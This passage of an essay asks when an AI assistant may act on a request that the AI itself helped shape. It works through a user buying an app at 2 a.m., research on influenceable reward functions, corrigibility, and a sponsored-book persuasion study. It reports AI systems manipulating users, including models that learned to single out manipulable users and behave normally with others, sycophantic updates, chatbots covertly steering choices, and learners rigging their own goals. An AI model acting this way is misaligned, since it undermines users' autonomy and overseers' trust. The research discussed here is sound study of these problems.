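### What follows for Dana

Suppose Dana's provider earns a commission on the app. A court would probably not shift the burden of proof over such a small purchase, since many people buy a year's subscription to a meditation app for ordinary reasons. An agent's duties apply to purchases of any size, and they give clearer answers.

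In the information and argument cases, the assistant should tell her about the commission and then buy the app if she still wants it. Before buying, it must also have told her about any unfavourable trials it knew of, because an agent may not choose which material facts to disclose. In the framing case, it must tell her the full price as well.

Dana's nightly habit needs more care, because dependence can grow without any single improper act. In Morley v Loughnan, an 1893 law report reproduced on uniset.ca, Henry Morley lived almost continuously with his paid companion's family from 1883 until he died in 1891. The court found that the companion had come to dominate his whole life, and ordered the return of large gifts. Streak reminders give an assistant far less power over Dana than the companion had over Morley. The assistant can tell her that the reminders were designed to sell subscriptions,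 and obey if she still wants a subscription. If she relied on the assistant for most of her decisions, she should hear from someone else before it obeys.

The assistant shouldn't rely on her request at 2 a.m., even if it discloses the commission immediately. It used what she had confided to make a sale, and telling her so quickly, while she is still lonely and awake, is hardly fair. In the morning it can tell her about the commission and the reason for the timing. If she wants a second opinion, a friend would be a better choice than another of the provider's assistants, which wouldn't be independent, or a rival's assistant, which might have its own app to sell. If the purchase has already gone through, the provider should offer her a full refund and let her decide.

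If a friend had talked her into the app that night, the assistant could simply have bought it. The friend's motives might have been no better than the provider's, but the assistant wouldn't have betrayed her trust, and a request for a year of meditation would give it no reason to suspect that anyone else had.

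## The request must be compared with what the person would have wanted without the AI

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with this example, then supposes that the assistant's training rewarded it for keeping Alice satisfied, and that it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than urging her to eat vegetables. It soothes her, and she ends up truly content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

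If Alice had simply changed her mind, many people would order the food. The case is harder because the assistant's soothing helped produce her request. Several researchers have proposed ways to subtract an AI system's own effect on what people want. They were mostly asking what a system should be trained to maximise, not when a request has authority, but their work suggests a test for requests. Under this test, a request has authority if the person would have wanted the same thing had the AI done nothing. The no-AI baseline is how the person's wants would have developed in that case.

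### When the person doing the rating changes

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. For a robot that delivers parcels, the process has these parts:

- The states, written s, are the situations that can arise, such as where the robot and the parcels are.
- The actions, written a, are what the robot can do.
- A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′.
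- A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step, perhaps with one point per delivery.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the system's horizon, which is the number of steps it plans for.

The reward function in this picture never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind θ the person could be in. A state of mind includes anything that affects how the person rates the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process.

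Each version of the person can rate any action, including one the AI would take while the person was in a different state of mind. Similarly, a sober person can have firm views about how a barman should treat them when they are drunk.

A designer who keeps one reward function and treats the person's state of mind as another fact about the world must still decide whether the person's present self or future self should rate today's action. The obvious default, letting the present self rate each action, has serious problems.

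### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example of Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it later does nothing, he goes back to his old self. The two versions of Bob rate the system's actions like this:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
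| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which means that Bob rates each step according to his preferences at the time. If the system does nothing, it receives 10 at every step. If it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, it receives −100 at the first step, because Bob initially hates them, and 100 at each later step.

| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing Bob |
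|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Once the horizon exceeds two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person can move from one state of mind to another but can't return. If the system can get a higher average rating after influencing the person than it ever could without doing so, influence is the best policy over a long enough horizon. The later gains eventually outweigh the initial loss, which happens only once.

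The calculation assumes that Bob's original and later selves rate outcomes on the same scale, and it is hard to say what would make that true. A defender of real-time reward could argue that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad for Bob, his original self should have rated it at −10,000. But the later Bob could then raise his own figure in response, and the two would keep answering each other with larger numbers.

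Another example is more damaging because the person prefers to be left alone both before and after the AI influences them. At first, they rate inaction at 5 and influence at 0. The influence puts them in a happier mood, in which they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over three steps, leaving them alone scores 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system overrides the preference they hold in both moods because the happier mood raises their ratings of both options.

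Recommendation systems that plan ahead to maximise clicks come close to using real-time reward, since people click according to how they feel at the time. Language models usually learn from people who rate an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them. Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to pick them out and behave normally with everyone else. A milder version of the problem affected real users in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering and OpenAI withdrew it. The company thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

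### Whose ratings should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. In the table, R(aₜ; θ) is the rating a person in state of mind θ gives the action at step t, and Σ means the sum over all steps. The person's state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(aₜ; θₜ) | It pays to make people easier to please |
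| Final reward | Σ R(aₜ; θ_H) | Objections stop counting once influence has removed them |
| Initial reward | Σ R(aₜ; θ₀) | It holds people to their old wants |
| Natural-shift reward | Σ R(aₜ; θ), averaged over the states of mind the person would have had at step t without the AI | It can still push people into lives they dislike |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(aₜ; θₜ), but only with policies that leave the person's states of mind to develop as they would have without the AI | It rules out helpful influence too |
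| Myopic reward | R(aₜ; θₜ) for the next step only | Some influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(aₜ; θ*), where θ* is a version of the person chosen as correct | Someone has to choose θ* |
| Unambiguous desirability | Any policy that every reachable version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | Often only inaction qualifies |

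Final reward is even worse for Bob than real-time reward. With a one-step horizon, showing him conspiracy theories earns 100, because Bob does the rating after they have changed him, while doing nothing earns only 10.

A system trained with myopic reward, which ignores the future, would have no incentive to change the original Bob. But such a system would choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses trust only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem, though they may also let a system discover how to make people addicted. It can be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. One that picks a single video at a time but is scored on how long people stay can gradually learn to plan for the whole visit as the company retrains it.

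Initial reward seems safer, because changing the ratings doesn't increase the system's reward. It works if the developer measures Bob's preferences before he has seen any conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when they are measured, the system keeps him one, and draws him back if he starts to drift away by chance. Charlie, in another example, uses a therapy chatbot whose developer measured his preferences while he still approved of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns even if he was bound to question them eventually.

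### The reluctant poet

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows that initial reward can also lead a system to change people. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He never gets round to it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

A system that maximises initial reward pushes Derek into poetry, because he rates that highly while he is ambitious. It then keeps him there, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is a poet. A system that maximises real-time reward, which did badly with Bob, does not push Derek into poetry.

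Carroll and colleagues consider pushing Derek undesirable, though they accept that readers may disagree. Some will, since people do pursue ambitions they know will make them miserable, and a friend who helped Derek start writing wouldn't obviously have wronged him. Keeping him at it year after year once he wants to stop is harder to defend.

Natural-shift reward is the objective closest to the test for requests. At each step, it uses the ratings the person would have given at that point if the AI had done nothing. Under this objective, the AI leaves Bob alone and lets Charlie outgrow his unhealthy ideas if he would have done so anyway. If Alice would have tired of her diet without any soothing, her order for fast food counts.

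But this objective fails Derek too. Without the assistant, he would have gone on longing to be a poet and not writing, so the objective uses the ratings of a Derek who never became a poet and leaves out those of the Derek who did. The same problem could arise whenever an AI changes someone's circumstances, because the person they would have been without it doesn't have to live with the result.

The constrained objective avoids this by forbidding the system to change the person's states of mind at all. In the examples of Bob and Derek, that leaves the system nothing to do. It would also rule out most teaching and therapy, whose purpose is to change how someone thinks.

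### When every version of the person agrees

Unambiguous desirability, the last of the eight objectives, allows the system to influence a person only if every version of the person it could bring about, including the current one, rates its policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would have preferred the career they ended up in, but every version of Taylor thinks either career is better than staying stuck. The system may therefore encourage Taylor towards either one.

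Agreement like this is rare when people's values change a great deal. The original Bob vetoes every conspiracy theory, so the system does nothing. The other Bob hates inaction just as much, but he can't veto it, because the rule measures every other option against inaction. The rule therefore favors the original Bob, and its result seems right mainly because most readers already side with him.

A tired woman is lying on the sofa, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has started exercising, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. The ratings and how they change are the same as in Bob's case, but here many people would want the trainer to nudge her. A rule that uses only this information can't treat the two cases differently.

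Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit bad influence or are too cautious to be useful. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can go wrong, not that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no general theory of how to do it. Still, the trainer example suggests that a designer can't rely only on how people rate the results and has to know something about how a change came about, as in Ammann's account of legitimate value change.

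### Training that gives no credit for persuasion

A designer could instead remove the AI's reason to influence people and let their wants develop as they may. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate", such as someone's political beliefs, if it is easy to harm on purpose and its ideal state is hard to specify. Their method scores an action only for the good it does other than by changing the delicate part.

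Suppose Dana's assistant considers sending her a streak reminder. Ordinary training would score the reminder by everything that follows, including a subscription she buys because the reminder made her want it. Path-specific training compares the reminder with a default action, such as sending nothing. It scores the reminder as if Dana wanted what she would have wanted under the default, so the reminder gets no credit for making her want the app.

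Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes time and earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but somebody is standing on it, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary system pushes them in. A path-specific system calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short path, because the way is now clear.

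This last detail matters for obedience. An assistant trained in this way would have no reason to create a want in Dana just to satisfy it. But if she came to want the app anyway, even as a side effect of something the assistant did, it would still act on her request. The method fits quite well with the view that a sincere present request is enough, whose defenders wanted to forbid the assistant from shaping a person's wants but still have it obey the person. It may also be easier to apply than a ban on manipulation, since nobody has to detect the manipulation afterwards.

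Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences doesn't stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific training in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people became more interested in whatever they were shown. The training slowed the drift in their preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Some drift occurred even when a program recommended articles at random. The method is safe only if unintended influence is mostly harmless, which is hard to prove. If the articles someone finds most interesting also radicalise them, a system could cause that harm just by predicting their tastes well.

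Designers also have to choose the default action and decide what counts as delicate. If a company didn't classify Dana's late-night moods as delicate, its assistant would still have a reason to worsen them when that increased sales.

### Choosing whom to ask

An assistant can also steer what people seem to want by choosing when and how to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their goal while already pursuing it. It compares such a system to a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. The child scores 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. The mother would recommend banker and the father doctor. A child who knows this and wants the highest score asks the mother, and so chooses the career while seeming to learn which one is right.

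Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. Dana's assistant could be in the same position as the child. If Dana would say yes at 2 a.m. and no at breakfast, the assistant can determine her answer by choosing when to ask.

A system may also have a reason not to ask. In one of their simulations, both parents would answer "doctor", and the system already has this information. But until it asks, its goal gives each career half the weight, so it never asks and goes straight for the banker's money. This earns 4.9 points by its own calculation, but −0.1 by the standard it would have learned from either parent. Similarly, an assistant that already had Dana's consent from the night before would have a reason not to ask her again.

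Making a process unriggable isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program normally gets a point for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the scoring so that it gets the point for losing. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half either way, so on average it has rigged nothing. The program still reverses the scoring, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

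Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer learning processes that are uninfluenceable, in which the goal depends only on facts that the system's actions can't alter. They imagine telling an AI to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The AI can write the goal itself. If the instruction instead uses a no-AI baseline, referring to the goal that person would have written "if we had not turned you on", the AI gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

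A learning process that people can modify while the system is running is almost certainly riggable, so people would have to settle a great deal in advance to make the process uninfluenceable. But an assistant takes requests because people can change their minds and expect it to follow. Dana might change her mind because of something true that the assistant told her, and a goal fixed by what she would have wanted without the assistant couldn't take account of that.

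### Monday's wish and Tuesday's mind

Max Harms, by contrast, proposes an AI whose only objective is to defer to human control. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) calls such a system corrigible, meaning open to correction. If a principal told it to maximise profits, it would ask over what period and within what limits, and make sure that the principal could stop it at any time. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. According to Wiblin, no AI company is working on this strategy.

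A corrigible system must not treat its principal's wishes as targets to achieve by any means. Suppose that on Monday a man wishes he enjoyed exercise, but doesn't trust an AI to alter his mind. A system that aimed to fulfil that wish might do so by changing what he wants on Tuesday. A corrigible system should leave his mind alone unless he tells it otherwise, even if his caution is unjustified. He could still tell it to wake him at six and put his running shoes by the door.

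Alice's case is harder because her first instruction was to ignore some of her later ones. Potham and Harms want the system to give priority to new instructions when they conflict with earlier ones. The system would presumably check that she remembered her original request and then order the fast food. Alice would need some other way to hold herself to that request, as Dana would with the rule against buying after midnight.

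The proposal also needs a way to stop the system from steering what people ask for. An assistant could leave Alice's values unchanged, suggest pizza every evening because pizza is easy to order, and then obey her when she asks for it. Potham and Harms list manipulation among the things to test for, but a test needs a standard. One possible standard is what the principal would value if the machine had just frozen by chance. This baseline removes the AI for a minute rather than a lifetime. It would detect the effect of a message that pressured her, but a minute without the AI would do little to undo the effects of six months of suggestions.

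### What else shapes people's wants

The main objection to this approach is that other influences would also shape what a person wanted without the AI. If Dana's assistant had said nothing, she might have seen a rival app's advertisement on a bus, or gone on believing that meditation was only for monks. Hayek's point that most wants come from outside applies here too. It is not obvious why wants produced by advertisers, ignorance and bad habits should have more authority than those produced by an honest conversation with an AI system.

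The baseline is also hard to define. "Without the AI" could mean without one message, without this assistant or without any assistant at all, and in the last case Dana might ask a search engine instead. Researchers who study how social media platforms amplify content face the same choice, and have compared a platform's recommendations with posts in date order, another recommendation system, random posts and no platform at all. Each comparison can give a different answer about how much the platform influenced people.

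Comparing over a longer period creates another problem. Suppose Dana moved to Lisbon two years ago on her assistant's honest advice, and now asks it to book Portuguese lessons. Without the assistant, she would still be in Leeds and have no use for them. The test therefore implies that her request has no authority, which is absurd because her life is now in Lisbon. A shorter baseline would avoid this problem but miss slow influence.

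The test can also be too lenient. If Dana would have bought a meditation app that week anyway, an assistant that deliberately used her loneliness to sell her one would still pass. Under agency law, a disloyal agent isn't excused because the principal would have made the same choice anyway.

Defenders of the baseline can argue that it measures how much the assistant contributed to the request, even if it doesn't reveal what Dana authentically wants. They can add that this contribution deserves special scrutiny because the assistant also carries out the request, whereas the advertiser on the bus can influence Dana but can't spend her money. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the baseline a way to detect the assistant's influence rather than a test of authority. Knowing that Dana wouldn't have asked without the assistant is a reason to examine what it did. In the Lisbon case, it gave her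 good advice, so her request still has authority.

### Dana without the assistant

The strict test does badly in the information case. If Dana would never have heard of the app without her assistant, her request fails the test, even though the assistant gave her only accurate prices and trial results. Her request would also fail if it depended on an honest argument she wouldn't have thought of herself. A defender could keep true information and sound arguments in the baseline and subtract everything else, but would then have to decide which influences are acceptable. The baseline was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that question. The unanimity rule does better, because Dana would probably prefer being told the facts to not being told them, both before and after hearing them.

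In the framing case, Dana's request should be compared with what she would have wanted if the full price had been stated plainly. The provider can estimate the framing's effect by showing the plain price to a random half of its customers. If almost as many of them buy, the framing probably made little difference. If far fewer buy, many of the other half's requests depended on the framing, but the provider can't tell from the results whether Dana's did. To find out, the assistant would have to tell her the full price and ask her again.

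Her request also fails the strict test in the habit case if the reminders created her wish to continue, even if she signed up because she hoped they would. Under the unanimity rule, the assistant can buy the subscription if both the Dana who signed up and the Dana who now meditates every night prefer the reminders to having none. If the earlier Dana would have objected, the rule forbids the reminders, but it gives less guidance once the habit exists because they have already been sent. Path-specific training would have helped earlier by giving the assistant no credit for subscriptions that its reminders had led people to want.

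The 2 a.m. case is the clearest. Dana would probably not have asked for the app that night without the offer, so her request fails the comparison. The assistant can get closer to what she would have wanted without the offer by saying nothing more about the app until the next day, since one message loses much of its influence overnight. If she then brings up the app herself, the offer may still be influencing her, but the assistant has a much better reason to buy it.

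If the assistant has to raise the subject, it shouldn't choose when, because it could pick the moment the person is most likely to agree, just as a child could pick the parent more likely to say yes. Whenever a sale begins at night, the provider could require the assistant to confirm it at noon the next day. This should happen automatically, because an assistant that earns credit for sales has an incentive not to ask again once the person has said yes.

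## The request is only evidence of what the AI should do

Asking Dana at noon prevents the assistant from choosing a favorable time to ask, but the timing still affects her answer. Between two meetings she may say no to anything that costs money, and on the sofa that evening she might say yes again. Some researchers doubt that either answer has to be the one she really means, because people often work out what they want while answering. They think the assistant should stop looking for a request with authority and instead use what Dana says as evidence of how to meet some other standard.

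### Wants that form in the asking

*Constructive Alignment* gathers the psychological evidence for this. People's stated preferences depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people tend to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no firm preference beforehand. The paper concludes that asking people what they want is itself an intervention. It also separates four layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. At 2 a.m. Dana might want comfort, hope to sleep better and think of herself as careful with money. Her request expresses only some of this.

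*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes choosing as a process with three stages. People judge the options by separate values, such as cost and comfort, weigh those values against each other if they can, and then decide. The weighing is easy for groceries, but it may be impossible for someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country that offers security without political freedom. That person may prefer neither option and yet not be indifferent between them. An assistant that presses for an answer will probably get one, but it won't reflect a preference the person already had.

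The evidence is strongest for weak or uncertain preferences, so it probably doesn't apply much to someone who has been a vegetarian for twenty years. A preference also doesn't have to exist beforehand to have authority. A jury forms its verdict in the jury room, and the verdict is still binding. But the verdict would have much less authority if the defendant's lawyer had been in the room. Dana's situation is closer to that, because the assistant helps form the preferences it then acts on.

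### Intentions have causes

Mitelut and colleagues develop this point in *Position* (2024), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. A capable AI can influence the causes of people's intentions, so a system that aims only to match those intentions can succeed by changing them. Truthfulness isn't enough to prevent this, since a truthful assistant still chooses which truths to mention. Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems also have a separate objective of preserving people's long-term agency, broadly their ability to keep making and carrying out their own choices.

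In a 2023 version of the argument, they added that people lack biological and psychological defences against losing agency. Pain tells someone that a pan is hot, but nothing comparable tells them that they have stopped choosing their own news. They also ran simulations, which assume a simple environment and an agent that recommends actions. The agent learns by a standard method called temporal-difference learning. It keeps an estimate V of how good each situation s is, and corrects the estimate after every step:

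V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the latest reward, s′ is the next situation, γ sets how much future rewards count, and α sets the size of the correction. No term measures how many choices the person still has. The simulations showed that agency loss can occur under these conditions, but they were too simple to show how common it would be among real users.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested actual assistants on six behaviours related to human agency, using language models to write the user queries and grade the replies. The assistants gave low to moderate support for agency, and neither greater capability nor training to follow instructions consistently improved it. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. The results fit the claim that following people's intentions doesn't automatically protect their agency, but because the users were simulated,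 the benchmark couldn't measure whether real people lost agency.

Agency is an awkward standard on its own, because people give up options on purpose, as when they marry or join a monastery. An assistant that guarded those options would hinder them. Increasing one person's agency can also reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses assistants that increase a user's empowerment, meaning roughly how far the user's actions can affect what happens next, and describes how they can reduce a bystander's. For example, an assistant that books every meeting room in case its user needs one would give the user more options and leave other people with fewer.

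### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues judge what an AI should do by the norms of its job, as we already do with people. When a patient asks for antibiotics, the doctor learns that the patient feels ill and expects a pill, but medical norms determine whether to prescribe. A passport clerk has different norms, and should process a valid application without considering whether the applicant ought to travel. Similarly, a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant.

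They argue that training already works more like this than developers' descriptions suggest. Developers typically ask the people they hire to rate a model's answers whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would personally like to have it. The ratings therefore train the model to meet a standard for assistants in general.

On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's values. When someone faces a choice like the emigrant's, it explains the options and leaves the decision to them. It recognises that someone's values can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people's interests, so it wouldn't hoard meeting rooms.

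A simpler standard would be what the user would want if she were better informed. That works when people change their minds because they learn something, such as the price of a rival app. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it fails when values change for other reasons, because then neither the old values nor the new ones are better informed. They use role norms for those cases. But they have only sketched their ideal of an assistant, and they don't explain how to tell one of Dana's values from a passing wish, or how badly the two must conflict before the value takes precedence.

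### Governing the path of a person's wants

*Constructive Alignment* moves furthest from the individual request, because it treats the whole path of someone's preferences as the thing to govern. It takes Carroll and colleagues' model of changing preferences and adds the person's beliefs and the way the system presents its options, which designers control. The system tries to improve the person's estimated well-being along the whole path, subject to five constraints:

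| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of preference stays within a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person doesn't much wish that things had gone differently |
| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect the person's preferences don't grow |
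| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

The assistant that soothed Alice into contentment with fast food would pass if reflective endorsement were the only test, since Alice has no complaint at the end. Bounded influence might rule that assistant out. It measures the distance Δ between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. Each step's distance must stay within a maximum δ, and the sum over all steps must stay within a budget B. Gradual soothing could stay within δ at every step and still exceed B.

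The paper doesn't fix the size of B, and designers must also choose the baseline. For an AI tutor, the paper suggests a comparison with a human tutor. For someone with an addiction, a baseline of no intervention could preserve the addiction. The paper acknowledges that designers who model changes in preferences must also decide which changes count as improvements, and it presents its constraints as only one possible set.

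Caution also has drawbacks. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses a simplified model to suggest that highly personalised assistants may slow people's adaptation to changing norms, because the assistants keep representing their users' old values.

### What is left for the request to do

*Giving Practical Reasons* separates three ways of giving someone a reason. A speaker can create a new reason, reveal a reason that already existed, or trigger one. On this position, requests lack the authority to create reasons. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, illustrates triggering with someone who already has a rule to keep enough money for the rent. A price rise can give that person a reason to skip a purchase, but it didn't create the rule.

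A request can trigger a role norm in the same way. If a good assistant books the trips its user describes, then describing a trip gives the assistant a reason to book it. The passport clerk's norms work like this, giving an application nearly all the force of a command.

Another advantage of treating a request as evidence is that evidence comes in degrees. Suppose that before Dana asks, the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that a year's subscription would serve her well. Suppose also that people it would serve well are ten times as likely to ask for it unprompted as people it wouldn't. An unprompted request then raises the odds from 3:7 to 30:7, or an 81% chance. But a clever offer at a weak moment also gets many people to ask who wouldn't benefit. If those who would benefit are now only one and a half times as likely to ask, the same request raises the chance to just 39%. This approach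 gives the shaped request less weight without anyone having to decide whether the want was really Dana's, which is probably the best argument for the position.

A request can also limit what an AI may do, because some actions require the permission it gives. Weltman considers someone who plans to ask a friend to stop him from ordering unhealthy food. If the friend knows this and cancels his french fries before he asks, she oversteps, however good her evidence. Weltman says this is because she lacks his consent. An assistant that was certain Dana would love the app would still need her permission to charge her card.

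The philosophers Mark Lance and Quill Kukla, as Weltman reports, argue that treating a request as mere evidence of what the speaker desires is a way of defying it. Permission doesn't fully answer this complaint. Suppose Dana asks for the salt and her neighbour considers her blood pressure before deciding whether to pass it. He has her permission, but she would still be right to feel that he had ignored her. If a request is only evidence of what the AI should do, an assistant could decline even a calm request that nobody had shaped, because it had better evidence of what would serve her. That revives the case against an AI that second-guesses people. Defenders of the position can reply that a good assistant follows norms that require it to do ordinary things when people ask, but this gives requests back much of the authority that the position was meant to remove.

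### Who writes the norms

If requests don't settle what an assistant should do, whoever sets its standards gains power. Mitelut and colleagues (2023) argued that AI systems, rather than people, must increasingly evaluate effects on human agency. An assistant would then be judging its own influence. If the standards come from the norms of the assistant's role, the power goes mainly to developers. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that doctors and teachers can't set and revise the terms of their roles by themselves, whereas a developer designs its assistant's relationship with users and can keep changing it.

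Developers might not notice that they were making a choice. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds that work on alignment often leaves its normative concepts unspecified and rarely gives theoretical reasons for its design choices. Developers could let a model pick up the norms from examples, but *Reading the Room* (2026) found that language models tend to over-imitate, copying behaviour that isn't a norm, much as children do. An assistant that learned its role from sales chats might mistake the countdown clock for part of its job.

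Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate its norms, and that people can agree on broad requirements without settling every detail of training. If they can't agree, the system could follow norms they would hypothetically accept. Where a person's use of a system hardly affects anyone else, that person could use one with standards of their own.

Public norms have the advantage that outsiders can check whether a developer follows them. A regulator can read a rule against timing sales offers to a user's distress, and an auditor can check the logs for violations, but neither can inspect whether a want is authentic. Still, people who can read a norm can't necessarily change it. OpenAI, for example, publishes its Model Spec but decides what goes into it. Hypothetical agreement protects users even less if the developer works out what everyone would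 have accepted.

Lange would limit developers' power through fiduciary duties, the duties of someone trusted to look after others' interests. A developer that invites people to rely on its assistant for months takes on duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The law often upholds such duties even when a contract disclaims them, so a company couldn't easily escape them through its terms of service. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) considers the worry that an assistant with such duties would refuse to recommend a vape. It answers that a fiduciary should advise people and respect their autonomy, without acting as a moral authority.

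That is a sensible answer, but it is also a decision about how much a request should count. The problem of where to draw the line now arises in setting the norms. It may be easier to solve there, because people with no stake in a sale can set a general rule before anyone makes a request. They would still have to say which influences an assistant may use, and a rule against manipulation would reopen the dispute over what manipulation is.

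### How much Dana's words tell the assistant

In the information case, Dana's request is better evidence than if she had known nothing about the app, because someone who has seen the prices and trial results is more likely to ask for it only if it suits her. The assistant should therefore buy the app. This view avoids the odd result of the no-AI baseline, under which true information counted against her.

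The argument case usually has the same answer, but if the argument would have persuaded almost anyone, her agreement is little evidence of what the assistant should do. The assistant should then check its own reasoning about whether the yearly plan fits her goal. If a monthly plan fits better, it should tell her and let her choose.

In the framing case, her request shows that she likes a saving, but it is much weaker evidence of whether she thinks the app is worth the full price. The assistant should state that price and ask again, since her second answer will be better evidence.

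The three versions differ on Dana's nightly habit. A good assistant would find out whether the sessions still give her what she hoped to get from them, and buy the subscription if they do. Under *Constructive Alignment*, the answer depends on the months of reminders, which might have moved her preferences too far, whatever she now asks for. Under the agency standard, it depends on whether she can still easily stop.

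Dana's request at 2 a.m. is weak evidence of what the assistant should do, and a good assistant would wait until the next day. Mitelut and colleagues' standard gives little reason to object to this one purchase, since a subscription hardly affects her long-term agency. It would give much stronger reason to object if the assistant learned that lonely people buy more and began to encourage loneliness.

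## Whether people keep a shaped want once they learn what shaped it

Explaining the 2 a.m. offer to Dana in the morning and asking her again helps only if she drops the want when it isn't really hers and keeps it when it is. Christman's revised test makes this nearly true by definition. In a few recent experiments, people learned what had shaped a choice or a belief and then reconsidered it. They gave up some shaped beliefs far more readily than they gave up a shaped choice.

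### The sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software picked a random fifth of the books they saw and marked them as sponsored, without most readers knowing. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, they suited readers no better than the rest, and people choosing without any influence would have picked one about 20% of the time.

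One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. For some, the chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For others, it had instructions to persuade, either with no further conditions, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, or with orders to hide what it was doing.

| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept their book at first | Kept it after debriefing |
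|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its purpose | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless it tried to persuade people. The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by less than six points, a drop that could be due to chance. Concealment made the chatbot less effective, but it still sold far more sponsored books than the search page, and few people noticed.

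The chatbot rarely lied. It praised the sponsored books and connected them to what readers had said they liked. But the tactics most closely associated with readers choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them in flat, unappealing terms. These associations don't show that the tactics caused the choices, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

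### Keep the book or take a dollar

After choosing, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The last two columns of the table show the results. The share of people keeping their book hardly changed in the search group but fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups.

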